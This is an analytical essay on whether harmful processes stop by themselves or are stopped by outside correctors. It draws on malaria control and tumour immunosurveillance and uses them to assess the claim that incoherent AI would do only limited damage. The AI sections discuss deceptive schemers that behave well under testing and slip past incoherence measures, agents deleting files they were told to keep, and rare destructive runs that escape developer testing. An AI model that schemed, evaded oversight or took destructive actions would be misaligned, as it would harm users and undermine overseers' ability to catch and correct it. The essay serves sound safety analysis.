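# Mistaking external correction for self-limitation: what stops runaway processes, and what this implies for incoherent AI

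## What is the difference between a process that stops itself and one that is stopped?

A harmful process that grows, such as a fire, an infection or a bank run, can end because it reaches limits that its own growth creates or because something outside it stops it. The two endings often look the same afterwards, because most records include only how large the process grew and when it shrank. The difference matters for predicting what a similar process will do where outside help is slower, weaker or absent.

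This difference also bears on the argument that incoherent artificial intelligence (AI) would do only limited damage because harmful processes with no goal behind them tend to end by themselves. Incoherent AI here means AI whose failures do not serve any consistent goal. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) likened its risks to industrial accidents and misinformation, and expected the incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) have since measured how incoherent the failures of current models are in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and the AI company Anthropic, in a summary of that work, describes such failures as behaviour that "doesn't optimize for any consistent objective". The argument depends on the premise that processes without a goal tend to end by themselves, and the comparison with industrial accidents gives some reason to question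 it, since many of those accidents end when a crew arrives or an operator closes a valve.

### The terms

*Self-limitation* means that a process slows or stops because of its own effects on itself or on what it consumes, with no separate system responding to it. For example, yeast fermenting wine makes alcohol that eventually poisons it, sometimes before the sugar runs out. *Depletion* is self-limitation in which a process stops because it has used up what it consumes, as a candle goes out when its wax is gone.

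*External correction* means that a separate system, the *corrector*, detects the process and acts against it. A cook who sees a pan catch fire and puts a lid on it is correcting the fire from outside. Other correctors include immune systems, predators, central banks and regulators.

A *preset limit* is a stop that designers install in advance, such as an oven timer that cuts the heat after forty minutes. It is hard to classify because it acts fast, without anyone having to notice a problem, yet the process does not stop itself. Without the timer, the food would go on burning. When predicting what would happen elsewhere, a preset limit belongs with the correctors, because someone would have to install it there too.

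### Two processes with one record

Suppose two processes each start at 1 unit on day 0 and double every day. The starved process has enough fuel to reach about 1,000 units, so it stops around day 10. The interrupted process has enough fuel to reach about a million, but an outsider shuts it down on day 10, at 1,024 units. Both records rise from 1 to about 1,000 and then go flat, and only very precise measurement would show a difference between them.

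The difference appears when the outsider behaves differently.

| What the outsider does | Final size, starved process | Final size, interrupted process |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on day 10 | about 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Acts on day 11 | about 1,000 | 2,048 |
| Acts on day 13 | about 1,000 | 8,192 |
| Never acts | about 1,000 | about a million, on day 20 |

The *response delay* is the time between the start of a harmful process and the first effective action against it. Here it is ten days. Each further day of delay doubles the damage from the interrupted process but does not change the damage from the starved one.

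Without the outsider, the interrupted process would still stop at about a million units, because its fuel would run out too. Nearly everything that grows in a finite world is self-limiting in that sense, so asking whether a process stops by itself is useful only if we also ask at what size. The starved process's modest size also depends on its surroundings, since it would grow to a million units if it had a million units of fuel.

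### How to tell them apart

The most direct method is the *removal test*, which checks whether the process still stops, and at what level, after the corrector is removed by experiment or by accident. Malaria control in Uganda is a good example because the corrector was removed and then briefly restored. Teams sprayed insecticide inside houses in ten northern districts about every six months until 2014, when the programme moved elsewhere. The same districts got one more round in 2017.

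*The impact of stopping and starting indoor residual spraying on malaria burden* (Namuganga, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports case counts from local health facilities. At three sites, cases stayed low for four or five months after the last regular round of spraying and then climbed. From the tenth month on, they were more than five times the level before spraying was withdrawn. At nine other sites, a single round in 2017 reduced cases to about a sixth of their previous level within 8 to 12 months, but they had returned to that level after about 23 months. This is unusually clean field evidence of what was holding a disease down, although the health ministry also handed out free bed nets across the country in 2017 and 2018, which may account for part of the drop at the nine sites.

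Most removal tests happen by accident. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) collected 75 episodes in 61 countries in which malaria returned after control efforts had suppressed it. In the literature, 68 of them (91%) were attributed at least partly to a weakened control programme. Some programmes had lost funding because they were working. In Thailand, foreign donors phased out their help in 1970, after the share of blood samples testing positive had fallen to 1.7%; within six years it was 8.0%. The 91% deserves some caution, because only 45 of the 273 suggested causes were backed by in-depth analysis, and a search for resurgences leaves out places where control lapsed and malaria stayed away.

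Where nobody can remove the corrector, we may have to compare places that have one with places that don't. *Malaria incidence among children less than 5 years during and after cessation* (Okullo, Matovu and colleagues, 2017) compares the ten Ugandan districts that lost their spraying with ten control districts. A weakness of such comparisons is that correctors are put where the problem is worse. Uganda's programme chose districts with a heavy malaria burden, so the unsprayed districts were probably different from the start.

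Timing also helps to tell the two apart. If a corrector stops the process, the end should come earlier or later depending on when the corrector arrives, whereas a process that runs out of fuel should end at a time that depends on its supply. At five Ugandan sites with sustained insecticide spraying, Namuganga and colleagues found that malaria cases in the early years sometimes climbed almost to their old level just before the next round. This fits an insecticide that wears off, although malaria is also seasonal. If a decline begins before the corrector acts, that is strong evidence that the corrector didn't cause it. A decline that begins just afterwards is weaker evidence for the corrector than it looks, because people tend to act when harm is at its worst, and a process close to its own limit would be about to decline then anyway.

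The two kinds of process also leave different traces. A fire that a crew put out leaves wet, half-burnt timber rather than the ash of a fire that burned out. In the doubling example, the interrupted process leaves about 999,000 units of fuel untouched, so checking the fuel is enough to tell that it was interrupted. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory partly on the abundance of such traces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it with the example of a woman who cracks an egg for breakfast. Within two minutes there is a shell in the bin, raw egg on her fingers, an egg in the pan and a memory of cracking it. Traces of a corrector are good evidence that it acted, but they don't show whether the process would have stopped without it.

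A missing correlation is also not evidence that a corrector was idle, because a corrector that works very well can leave no correlation between its activity and what it controls. A heating system that holds a room at exactly 20 degrees burns more fuel on cold days, but the room's temperature is uncorrelated with the fuel burned.

### Why a fitted curve cannot settle it

A good fit to a logistic curve is not enough to show that a process stopped itself. The logistic equation is the standard formula for growth that starts fast, slows and levels off in an S-shape, and it includes a term for a ceiling. A good fit can therefore make the ceiling seem to belong to the process, even if something outside imposed it.

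Data from the growth phase contain almost no information about the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a family of curves that grow at a constant exponential rate until they reach half their final level, and only then begin to slow. All the curves coincide below the halfway mark of the lowest one, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken there would not be enough to identify the ceiling. The starved and interrupted processes are an even harder case, because they match until day 10.

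Waiting for the whole curve does not cure the problem, because a complete curve can give the ceiling and still be silent about what made it. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, work through an example with cells growing in a dish. Their equation is

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K) − δC

where C is the density of cells, r the rate at which they multiply, K the density at which multiplication would cease by itself, and δ the rate at which cells die. Liu and colleagues treat δ as cell death, but the same term would describe an outside agent that removes a fixed share of the cells every hour.

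Two dishes can produce the same growth curve even though cells are being removed from only one of them. In the first dish, r is 0.45 per hour, K is 3,900 cells per square millimetre, and δ is 0.15 per hour. In the second, r is 0.3, K is 2,600, and no cells are removed. Multiplying out the equation for the first dish gives a growth term of 0.45C − 0.15C, which is 0.3C, and a braking term of 0.45C²/3,900, which equals 0.3C²/2,600. These are the same terms as for the second dish, so from the same starting density both dishes follow the same curve and level off at 2,600. More data from these curves or better instruments would not tell the dishes apart. But if the removal stopped, the first dish would rise to 3,900 while the second stayed at 2,600.

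Telling the two dishes apart therefore requires an intervention, but not every intervention works. Liu and colleagues show that adding a toxin, which raises the death rate equally in both dishes, leaves the curves identical at any dose. Cutting the nutrients does separate them. If the cut lowers K by 1,200 in each dish, the equation gives a new resting level of 1,800 where removal is at work and 1,400 where it is not. Adding more correction may therefore not reveal whether correction was already at work.

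The logistic formula was never meant to show whether a process stops itself or is stopped. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) describes logistic-type models as "purely phenomenological", meaning that they reproduce the shape of growth without representing the mechanisms that end it.

### Where the process ends and its surroundings begin

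Every test so far assumes that the corrector is separate from the process, but whether it is separate depends on what one counts as part of the process. The American physician Jacob Bigelow, in *Self-Limited Diseases* (1835), defined a self-limited disease as one that "receives limits from its own nature, and not from foreign influences". His examples included chickenpox, measles and smallpox. By foreign influences he chiefly meant doctors and their remedies. Nobody had yet described the immune system, which a physician today would credit with ending a case of measles.

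Bigelow was right that measles limits itself, if the process is the illness of the whole patient, including the immune system. But if the process is only the multiplication of the virus, measles ends by external correction, because a separate system detects the virus and acts against it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second predicts better what will happen to a patient whose immune system is failing.

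A workable rule is to draw the boundary of a process around whatever will carry over to the new case. When a virus infects a new patient, for example, the boundary should include the virus but not the previous patient's immune system. The boundary also has to be set before anyone looks at how the process ended. Otherwise, a defender of self-limitation can always widen it to include whatever stopped the process, and every banking panic that a central bank ended would count as the financial system correcting itself.

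Bigelow also noticed that the body recovers from measles without treatment but not from syphilis, and that it heals a cut through muscle but not one through a large artery. Even if a corrector reliably stops one process, that is weak evidence that it will stop another.

### Masked tendencies

Philosophers call a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions a *disposition*. A fragile glass, for example, tends to shatter when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes such a glass wrapped in packing material. It does not break when struck, but on the usual view it is as fragile as before, and the packing only *masks* the disposition. Similarly, a process under external correction still tends to grow, but something outside it keeps that tendency from showing.

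The reverse case is even closer to the error at issue. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a Hater of Styrofoam within earshot who tears the dish apart on hearing it. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. An observer who had never noticed the Hater would attribute the breaking to the dish. In the same way, a process can seem to have a tendency to end when in fact an outsider ends it every time.

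The philosophers Choi and Gundersen reject the usual description of the glass. They argue that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Critics answer that a thing's dispositions should depend on the thing alone, and that an exact duplicate without the packing would plainly break when struck. This is the same boundary problem as before, with the packing in place of the immune system. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since both sides expect the glass to break if it is struck after the packing comes off.

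In practice, it matters whether an intervention reduces a tendency or only masks it. In a trial at Garki, in northern Nigeria, spraying and preventive drugs brought malaria under good control, but when they stopped, the disease quickly returned to its old level. *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, a review that recounts the trial, adds that such a return is not inevitable where transmission itself has fallen or access to treatment has greatly improved, provided those gains last. Such changes would seem to reduce the tendency itself.

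### Backup causes

The removal test can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills the dictator, and the second, seeing this, holds back. If the first had been absent, the second would have fired and the dictator would still have died. A removal test based only on whether the dictator died would therefore not count the actual killer as a cause. Lewis makes the general point in *Causation As Influence* (2000) that when two potential causes are present and either would have been enough, the effect depends on neither.

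A stop can have a backup, just as a killing can. Suppose a second outsider stood ready to shut down the interrupted process on day 13. If we removed the outsider who stopped it on day 10, the process would still stop, though only after reaching 8,192 units, eight times as many as on day 10. A careless observer would conclude that it stops by itself. To find out whether it does, we would have to remove both outsiders.

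The size and timing of an effect show which potential cause was only a backup. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken a moment later. Lewis's later theory therefore defines causation by how changes to the cause would affect when and how the effect happens, as well as whether it happens. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have broken sooner, but a slight change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Delaying the outsider by a day, as in the table above, is the same kind of test.

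Delaying a process is different from ending it, however. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February, but the forest still burns. The single round of spraying in northern Uganda in 2017 had much the same effect.

### Crediting a corrector too much

The reverse error is to credit an outside corrector with stopping a process that would have stopped anyway. If the outsider had intervened in the starved process on day 10, the process would have halted immediately afterward, and the outsider would very likely have claimed success.

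Bigelow worried about this error. Doctors almost always treated grave illnesses, so they rarely saw how those illnesses went when left alone. He listed signs that a disease was running its own course: patients who neglected remedies still recovered, respected practitioners vouched for opposite treatments, and trivial or homeopathic doses seemed to cure. Scarlet fever was a good example. One authority relied on stimulants, another on cold water, and others on bloodletting, and where they published figures, their patients died at least as often as those of more cautious colleagues.

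These were rough removal tests, but they served their purpose of ruling out the doctor as the explanation. They could not show what would happen without an immune system, because every patient had one. An observer can therefore be right that the visible corrector did nothing and still be wrong that the process stopped itself.

### External does not mean unreliable

An external stop can be reliable. At the five Ugandan sites where spraying continued year after year, cases in the fourth and fifth years were 85% below their starting level. A self-limiting process can also do enormous harm before it reaches its limit, as when a house fire that nobody fights burns until the house is destroyed. We therefore need to ask separately what stopped a process and how much damage it did first.

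External correction has its own ways of failing. People may withdraw it, as the donors did in Thailand. It may also stop working while still in place. *Resurgence of malaria in Uganda despite sustained indoor residual spraying* (Epstein, Maiteki-Sebuguzi and colleagues, 2022) reported such a case only a year after the 85% figure appeared. Or the process may pass the *capacity threshold*, the size beyond which it grows faster than its corrector can remove it. Suppose a process doubles every day and a corrector can remove 500 units a day. At 400 units, the process doubles to 800, loses 500 and shrinks to 300. At 600, it doubles to 1,200, loses 500 and grows to 700, and the corrector falls further behind every day after that.

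## Why do some researchers expect incoherent AI to do only limited damage?

The expectation goes back to a March 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, which answered a well-known argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human or human institution. In that argument, people build a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal, and it pursues the goal so single-mindedly that it overthrows humanity along the way. Sohl-Dickstein thought the single-mindedness was the weak step. The machine would have to be *supercoherent*, meaning that it behaves much more coherently than any human or human institution does. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they constantly sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein calls this being a "hot mess" and proposes that smarter entities tend to be more of a hot mess.

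If that is right, a superintelligent AI is less likely to work persistently against people. Without a consistent goal, it would have no lasting reason to hide its faults, gather power or resist repairs. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that we should worry less about a misaligned goal ending humanity, and compared the failures of incoherent AI to industrial accidents. This makes one very bad outcome look less likely, which readers can easily mistake for a limit on how bad the others could be. The essay doesn't argue that such accidents would be small or would end by themselves.

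### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances, who all had a PhD or were working towards one. Four of them drew up lists totalling 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one who had helped draw up the lists, sorted these entities by intelligence. Six others sorted them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal would explain an entity's behaviour. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis.

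One group ranked living creatures, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so it is unclear what the coherence ranking measured. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

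Another caveat in the essay is a stronger reason to doubt that the damage would be limited. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. An AI with ten times the capability of its predecessor and half the coherence would be five times as effective. Even if the survey were right about every entity on the list, we couldn't infer from it which of them could do the most harm. Sohl-Dickstein listed "how much damage an entity can do" among the questions for a later survey.

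Several readers of the essay argued that influence on the world matters more than coherence. One gave the example of a person who is far less consistent than amoebas but kills great numbers of them by pouring bleach down a drain, usually without a thought. To conclude that incoherence makes AI safe, one would have to show that coherence falls fast enough to offset the growth in power, and the survey could not measure either rate.

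### Obvious to whom?

The essay's most reassuring claim is that an AI's incoherence would be obvious all along. A supercoherent AI with the wrong goal, by contrast, might seem cooperative until it turned on us.

But an obvious fault does limited damage only if someone is watching, recognises the fault, is willing to hold back or repair the model, and does so before the harm is done. This is external correction, as described in the previous section, with the developer as the corrector. The removal test shows this dependence. If the same model ran with nobody reading its output, its faults would be just as obvious, and it would go on making them.

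The claim is also weaker for rare faults. Suppose a model does something destructive once in 10,000 runs. A developer who tests it 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, but it will occur about 100 times if customers run the model a million times. Inconsistency makes such a fault harder to track down, because the model will almost certainly get the task right when the developer repeats it after a complaint.

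The argument is partly right. A fault that nobody is hiding is easier to find than one that a capable AI is hiding, and a model with no stable goal won't plan to avoid being repaired. This is a good reason to expect correctors to do better against incoherent AI than against scheming AI, but it doesn't show that we could do without them.

### Measuring incoherence

The essay suggested in a footnote that one could restate the idea in terms of bias and variance, two standard components of statistical error. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, did this in a paper they presented at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

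A bathroom scale shows how the two components differ. If a scale reads 2 kg too heavy on average, that is its bias. If its readings also scatter around that average, typically by 1 kg, the scatter is its variance. Squaring makes the two add up:

error = bias² + variance

For the scale, the error is 4 + 1 = 5. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by error, here 1/5, or 20%. At 0%, a model fails the same way every time it fails, and at 100%, its failures have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues score a whole set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error.

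They ran each model at least 30 times on every question. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025 and now several generations old. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured error with a logarithmic score instead of squared distance, but the error still divides into the same two parts.

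Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.02 is variance, is 20% incoherent. A model with an error of 0.01, of which 0.008 is variance, is 80% incoherent. The second model is four times as incoherent, but its total error is a tenth of the first model's, and its variance is less than half as large.

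Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that comes from variance because they wanted to study what failures look like separately from how often they happen. That share doesn't predict how much harm a model will do. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post, the forum writer RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is variance, and RobertM asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to human interests. One answer is that if such a model did pursue a wrong goal, the goal would probably differ from run to run, so its copies would be less likely to work towards the same end. That would help, but it wouldn't limit the damage a single run could do.

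### Longer reasoning

The best-supported finding is that, on every task, models' errors were most incoherent on the questions where they reasoned longest or took the most actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

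*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the split. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can justify more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built, regardless of the model. This seems a fair objection to any claim about what goes on inside the models. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that failures on long tasks will vary, since longer real tasks also offer more ways to go wrong. RobertM, a much harsher critic on other points, accepts that the Anthropic paper could honestly have reported a link with task length.

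Later work on reasoning and consistency is mixed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the explanations of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that had failed at a task. Where words such as "because", "if" and "but" were rarest, 0.43% of the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89% where they were most common. This supports Hägele and colleagues, but the correlation was tiny, at 0.04. By contrast, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematics problems, wrong answers coincided more often in models that reason before answering than in models that don't. Both results can be true, because comparing reasoning with no reasoning is different from comparing long attempts with short ones. But if reasoning does make models repeat the same mistake, an operator who looks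 for disagreement between runs will miss it.

### Larger models

Whether more capable models fail more incoherently is a separate question, and it matters more for the hot mess theory. Hägele and colleagues found no consistent pattern. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The Gemma 3 family behaved similarly on MMLU, while larger Llama 3 models did not become less coherent even on the hardest questions. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, as though the networks had learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

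RobertM objected that the paper's abstract picked out the settings where incoherence rose, even though larger Gemma 3 models were more coherent on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also thought the toy experiment was irrelevant, because a small network misses the target because it lacks ability, not because it has the wrong goal.

In October 2026, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) raised a more technical criticism, based on running made-up answers through the code of the paper it criticizes. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, even though both models depart from their usual answer once in nine attempts. The scores differ because a model whose usual answer is right has almost no bias, so whatever error remains counts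 as variance. The squared-error version of the measure has the same problem, since the two models would score 0.89 and 0.11 by the same arithmetic.

Over a whole test, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number that are wrong. If a small model departs from its usual answers 60 times and is wrong 420 times, it scores 14%. A larger model that departs 20 times and is wrong 65 times scores 31%, although its answers vary only a third as often. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could explain why the score rises with model size. They re-analysed the paper's data for the hardest fifth of MMLU using four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. In all three model families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

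The original measure's score of 1.000 for the mostly correct model is sensible, because the model's few errors really are departures from its normal behaviour. Much of the confusion came from the name. Replying under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term for what they had studied. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract had "incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent" in their online summary.

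Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on 175 questions chosen so that a contradiction would be hard to excuse. One question was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Over 20 attempts at each question, the 16 mainstream models held on average the equivalent of 1.06 positions, where 1 would mean no contradictions. Because these were single questions, the result is little evidence about long tasks. Still, larger models contradict themselves less, which should worry anyone who counts on advanced AI being incoherent.

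### Failures that look alike in the score

RobertM complained that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", meaning models that behave well under testing in order to pursue some other goal later. Once a schemer acted on that goal, its failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. But during the tests it would mostly give the right answers, with a few ordinary slips, so it would score as highly incoherent, like the model that is right eight times out of nine. A high incoherence score therefore cannot rule out a schemer.

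The measure also groups together failures that need different repairs. Suppose an agent deletes files it was told to keep. It may have read the instruction and lost track of it many steps later, it may never have checked what the files were, or it may have considered everything and weighed it badly. One commentator on the paper proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, which should fix the first fault but not the other two. All three would add to variance if they occurred only in some runs, so the score doesn't show which repair to try.

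Another kind of failure might go unnoticed. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes models whose answers stay consistent with each other while gradually becoming less accurate, so they keep passing the usual checks. Measured against the right answers, this would be bias, but Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a well-defined target, such as a correct option or a set of software tests, and open-ended work often has none. Kinne founded a company around a method for detecting this drift and offers no measurements of how common it is in AI models. Still, the possibility weakens the claim that trouble will be obvious, because operators who rely on inconsistency as their warning sign would get no warning.

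### What happens within a run

Variation between runs does not show that harm stops within a run. To call incoherent failure self-limiting, we would need to know how consistent errors are within a single transcript, and the author who replied to RobertM listed this among the things the paper had not studied.

Some evidence also comes from Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These models were from early 2025, and today's are far better at long tasks. The results are still instructive because they varied greatly from run to run, which a high incoherence score would reflect, and the failures usually persisted.

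Other work suggests that errors within a run tend not to correct themselves. In *Re²* (2026), researchers cut off wrong answers after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had models continue from there. The more of the wrong answer a model inherited, the worse it did compared with starting afresh. *Re²* attributes long wrong answers mainly to critical mistakes near the start, while *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers 11 families of leading models, finds a gradual drift away from the steps that usually succeed. The two papers disagree about how a run goes wrong, but neither describes runs that reliably recover on their own, and although starting afresh would help, somebody has to decide to do it.

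Perhaps the best mathematical reason to expect limited damage is that random errors partly cancel. If each mistake moves some quantity one unit up or down at random, 10,000 mistakes will typically leave it about 100 units from where it began, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of mistakes. If every mistake moved it in the same direction, it would end up 10,000 units away. The distance still keeps growing when the mistakes are random, but more slowly.

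Mistakes also cancel out only if a later one can undo an earlier one. Suppose each run of an agent has a 1% chance of destroying records that have no backup. Over 100 runs, there is a 63% chance of losing some records, and the successful runs do not restore them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but they note that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually cannot return things to how they were and try again. They also write that variance typically accumulates over a run "unless there is an active correction mechanism".

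The first version of their online summary, as RobertM quotes it, contained the sentence "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI." Their example of an industrial accident is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The distraction serves no goal, but the core heats up just as it would after sabotage. How far the damage spreads depends on the plant's safety systems and on how soon somebody takes over the controls.

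## Do tumours stop growing by themselves?

Tumours have no goal, and some stay the same size for years or disappear without treatment. Either the tumour has reached a limit of its own or the immune system is holding it back. Researchers argued over which explanation was right for much of the twentieth century. The clearest evidence comes from mice, because researchers can disable a mouse's immune system and watch what happens to the tumour.

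### Lumps that did not grow

The laboratories of Robert Schreiber in St Louis and Mark Smyth in Melbourne published the key experiment in 2007. They injected mice under the skin with a low dose (25 micrograms) of methylcholanthrene, which causes sarcomas, or cancers of connective tissue. *Editing cancer with the immune system* (Wylie, 2008), which draws on Smyth's account, reports that only 15 to 20% of the mice quickly developed tumours, and the researchers set those animals aside. Many of the others had small lumps at the injection site that did not grow. Smyth had noticed such lumps in earlier mice, where they disappeared over a couple of hundred days. Anyone who only watched the mice would have concluded that these tumours stopped by themselves.

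Two hundred days after the injection, the researchers in effect ran a removal test by giving half of the remaining mice antibodies against two parts of the immune system. These were T cells, which kill infected or abnormal cells, and interferon gamma, a molecule that immune cells use to signal to each other. The other half received a control antibody. About 50% of the mice whose immune systems were disabled developed full-blown tumours where the lumps had been, compared with only a few of the controls. Some tumours still grew when the researchers waited up to 400 days before disabling the immune system. These lumps had kept their tendency to grow for more than a year while the immune system suppressed it.

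Aris, Barrio and Mordoh (2012) write in *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* that the lumps contained abnormal cells that rarely divided but formed tumours when the researchers transplanted them into mice without working immunity. The lumps were therefore not scar tissue. WashU's own account, *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state*, adds that the immune system slowed the cells' division and killed some of them, though not fast enough to clear the lump.

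The late tumours could have grown from newly cancerous cells rather than from cells already dormant in the lumps. Some of the chemical might have lingered and turned more cells cancerous months after the injection. A healthy immune system would have destroyed these cells as they appeared, but the antibodies would have prevented this.

To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure in mice born without adaptive immunity, the part of the immune system that learns to recognise particular targets and includes T cells. If new cancers were still forming after 200 days, they should have appeared in these mice too, since there were no T cells to stop them. But Aris and colleagues report that the antibodies made no difference in these mice. The late tumours in normal mice must therefore have grown from cells that were already cancerous. However, the mice without adaptive immunity had received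 only 5 micrograms of the chemical, and a smaller dose might also produce fewer late cancers.

This correction came early, when the lumps were typically no more than about half a centimetre across, but it failed in the mice that grew tumours straight away. How often it failed depends on what one counts as a tumour. Schreiber and Podack (2009; a different Schreiber) re-examined the data in *A critical analysis of the tumour immunosurveillance controversy for 3-MCA-induced sarcomas*. In two groups of normal mice, 18% and 21% had growing tumours by day 200. Counting every lump, however small, raises the figures to 56% and 47%. A laboratory that counted this way might have concluded that immunity made little difference.

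### Elimination, equilibrium and escape

Robert Schreiber's group had predicted these stable lumps in 2001, when it proposed the theory of *immunoediting*, which describes three outcomes when the immune system responds to a cancer. In *elimination*, immune cells destroy the cancer before anyone notices it. In *equilibrium*, they stop it from growing but cannot get rid of it, as happened with the lumps. In *escape*, the cancer grows despite them and becomes a tumour that a doctor can find. A cancer may go through all three in turn or skip some. Until 2007, the evidence for equilibrium was mostly indirect, such as cancers that went into remission for years.

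Tumours escape the immune system partly through selection. Suppose a small tumour has 1,000 cells, and T cells recognise all but 10 of them. If the T cells kill 985 of the cells they recognise, 15 cells remain, and the share that T cells don't recognise has risen from 1% to two-thirds. No cell had to change, although cancer cells do also mutate. Aris and colleagues list two further ways that tumours escape. Their cells may become resistant to the killing, or create surroundings that suppress immune cells.

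The theory therefore predicts that tumours from healthy animals are harder for an immune system to recognise than tumours that were never exposed to one. *A summary of two independent MCA induction immunoediting experiments* reports a test of this on 71 tumour cell lines, all from sarcomas caused by the same chemical.

| Where the tumour first grew | Share of transplants that grew in normal mice (two experiments) |
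|---|---|
| Normal mice | 97% and 100% |
| Mice without adaptive immunity | 64% and 60% |
| Mice also lacking some innate immune cells | 46% and 30% |

When the researchers transplanted tumours from the last two groups into mice without adaptive immunity, or without either kind of cell, every transplant grew. The tumours were able to grow, but a normal immune system could recognise them.

Tumours seen in the clinic make the immune system look weaker than it is, because they are mostly the ones it detects least well. Researchers who study patients miss the cancers it has already eliminated.

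### Hewitt's mice

The best-known dissent predates the theory. Hewitt, Blake and Walder (1976), in *A critique of the evidence for active host defence against cancer*, objected that nearly all the evidence for immunity against tumours came from tumours that researchers had caused with chemicals or viruses, or had transplanted between genetically mismatched animals. Hewitt's laboratory had bred two strains of mice for 20 years and transplanted tumours that arose spontaneously into mice of the same strain, which would not reject them as foreign tissue.

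Out of about 20,000 routine transplants, two failed to take, both in mice with a mutation that made them resist several tumours, and none regressed. The researchers also closely watched almost 10,000 tumours grown from 27 original ones. They had started many of the 10,000 with very few cells, and none regressed. For seven of the 27, they injected mice with irradiated tumour cells beforehand, much like a vaccination, and this made the mice more receptive to the tumour.

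By contrast, when other researchers transplanted a chemically induced sarcoma into mice of the strain it came from, 26% of the implants failed to take. Hewitt and colleagues thought this was because the powerful chemicals that laboratories use to cause cancer also suppress immunity, allowing tumours to arise that a healthy animal would have rejected. Most human cancers don't start that way, and Hewitt concluded that the field had been studying an artefact.

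A common reply is that chemically induced tumours provoke immunity more strongly because they carry more of the abnormal molecules that T cells recognise. DuPage, Mazumdar and colleagues trace the whole process to such molecules in *Expression of tumour-specific antigens underlies cancer immunoediting*. This explains why the two sets of experiments disagree, but it also accepts much of Hewitt's argument. If most human cancers carry few of these molecules, the 2007 lumps are a poor guide to them.

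A better reply is that, on the immunoediting theory, Hewitt's tumours had already escaped the immune system. They came from mice with working immune systems, and the laboratory found them because they had grown large enough for staff to notice or had made the animal ill. Such tumours should grow in almost every matching mouse, as the chemically induced tumours from normal mice in the table above did. Transplanting a tumour that has escaped can't show how many others the immune system stopped earlier.

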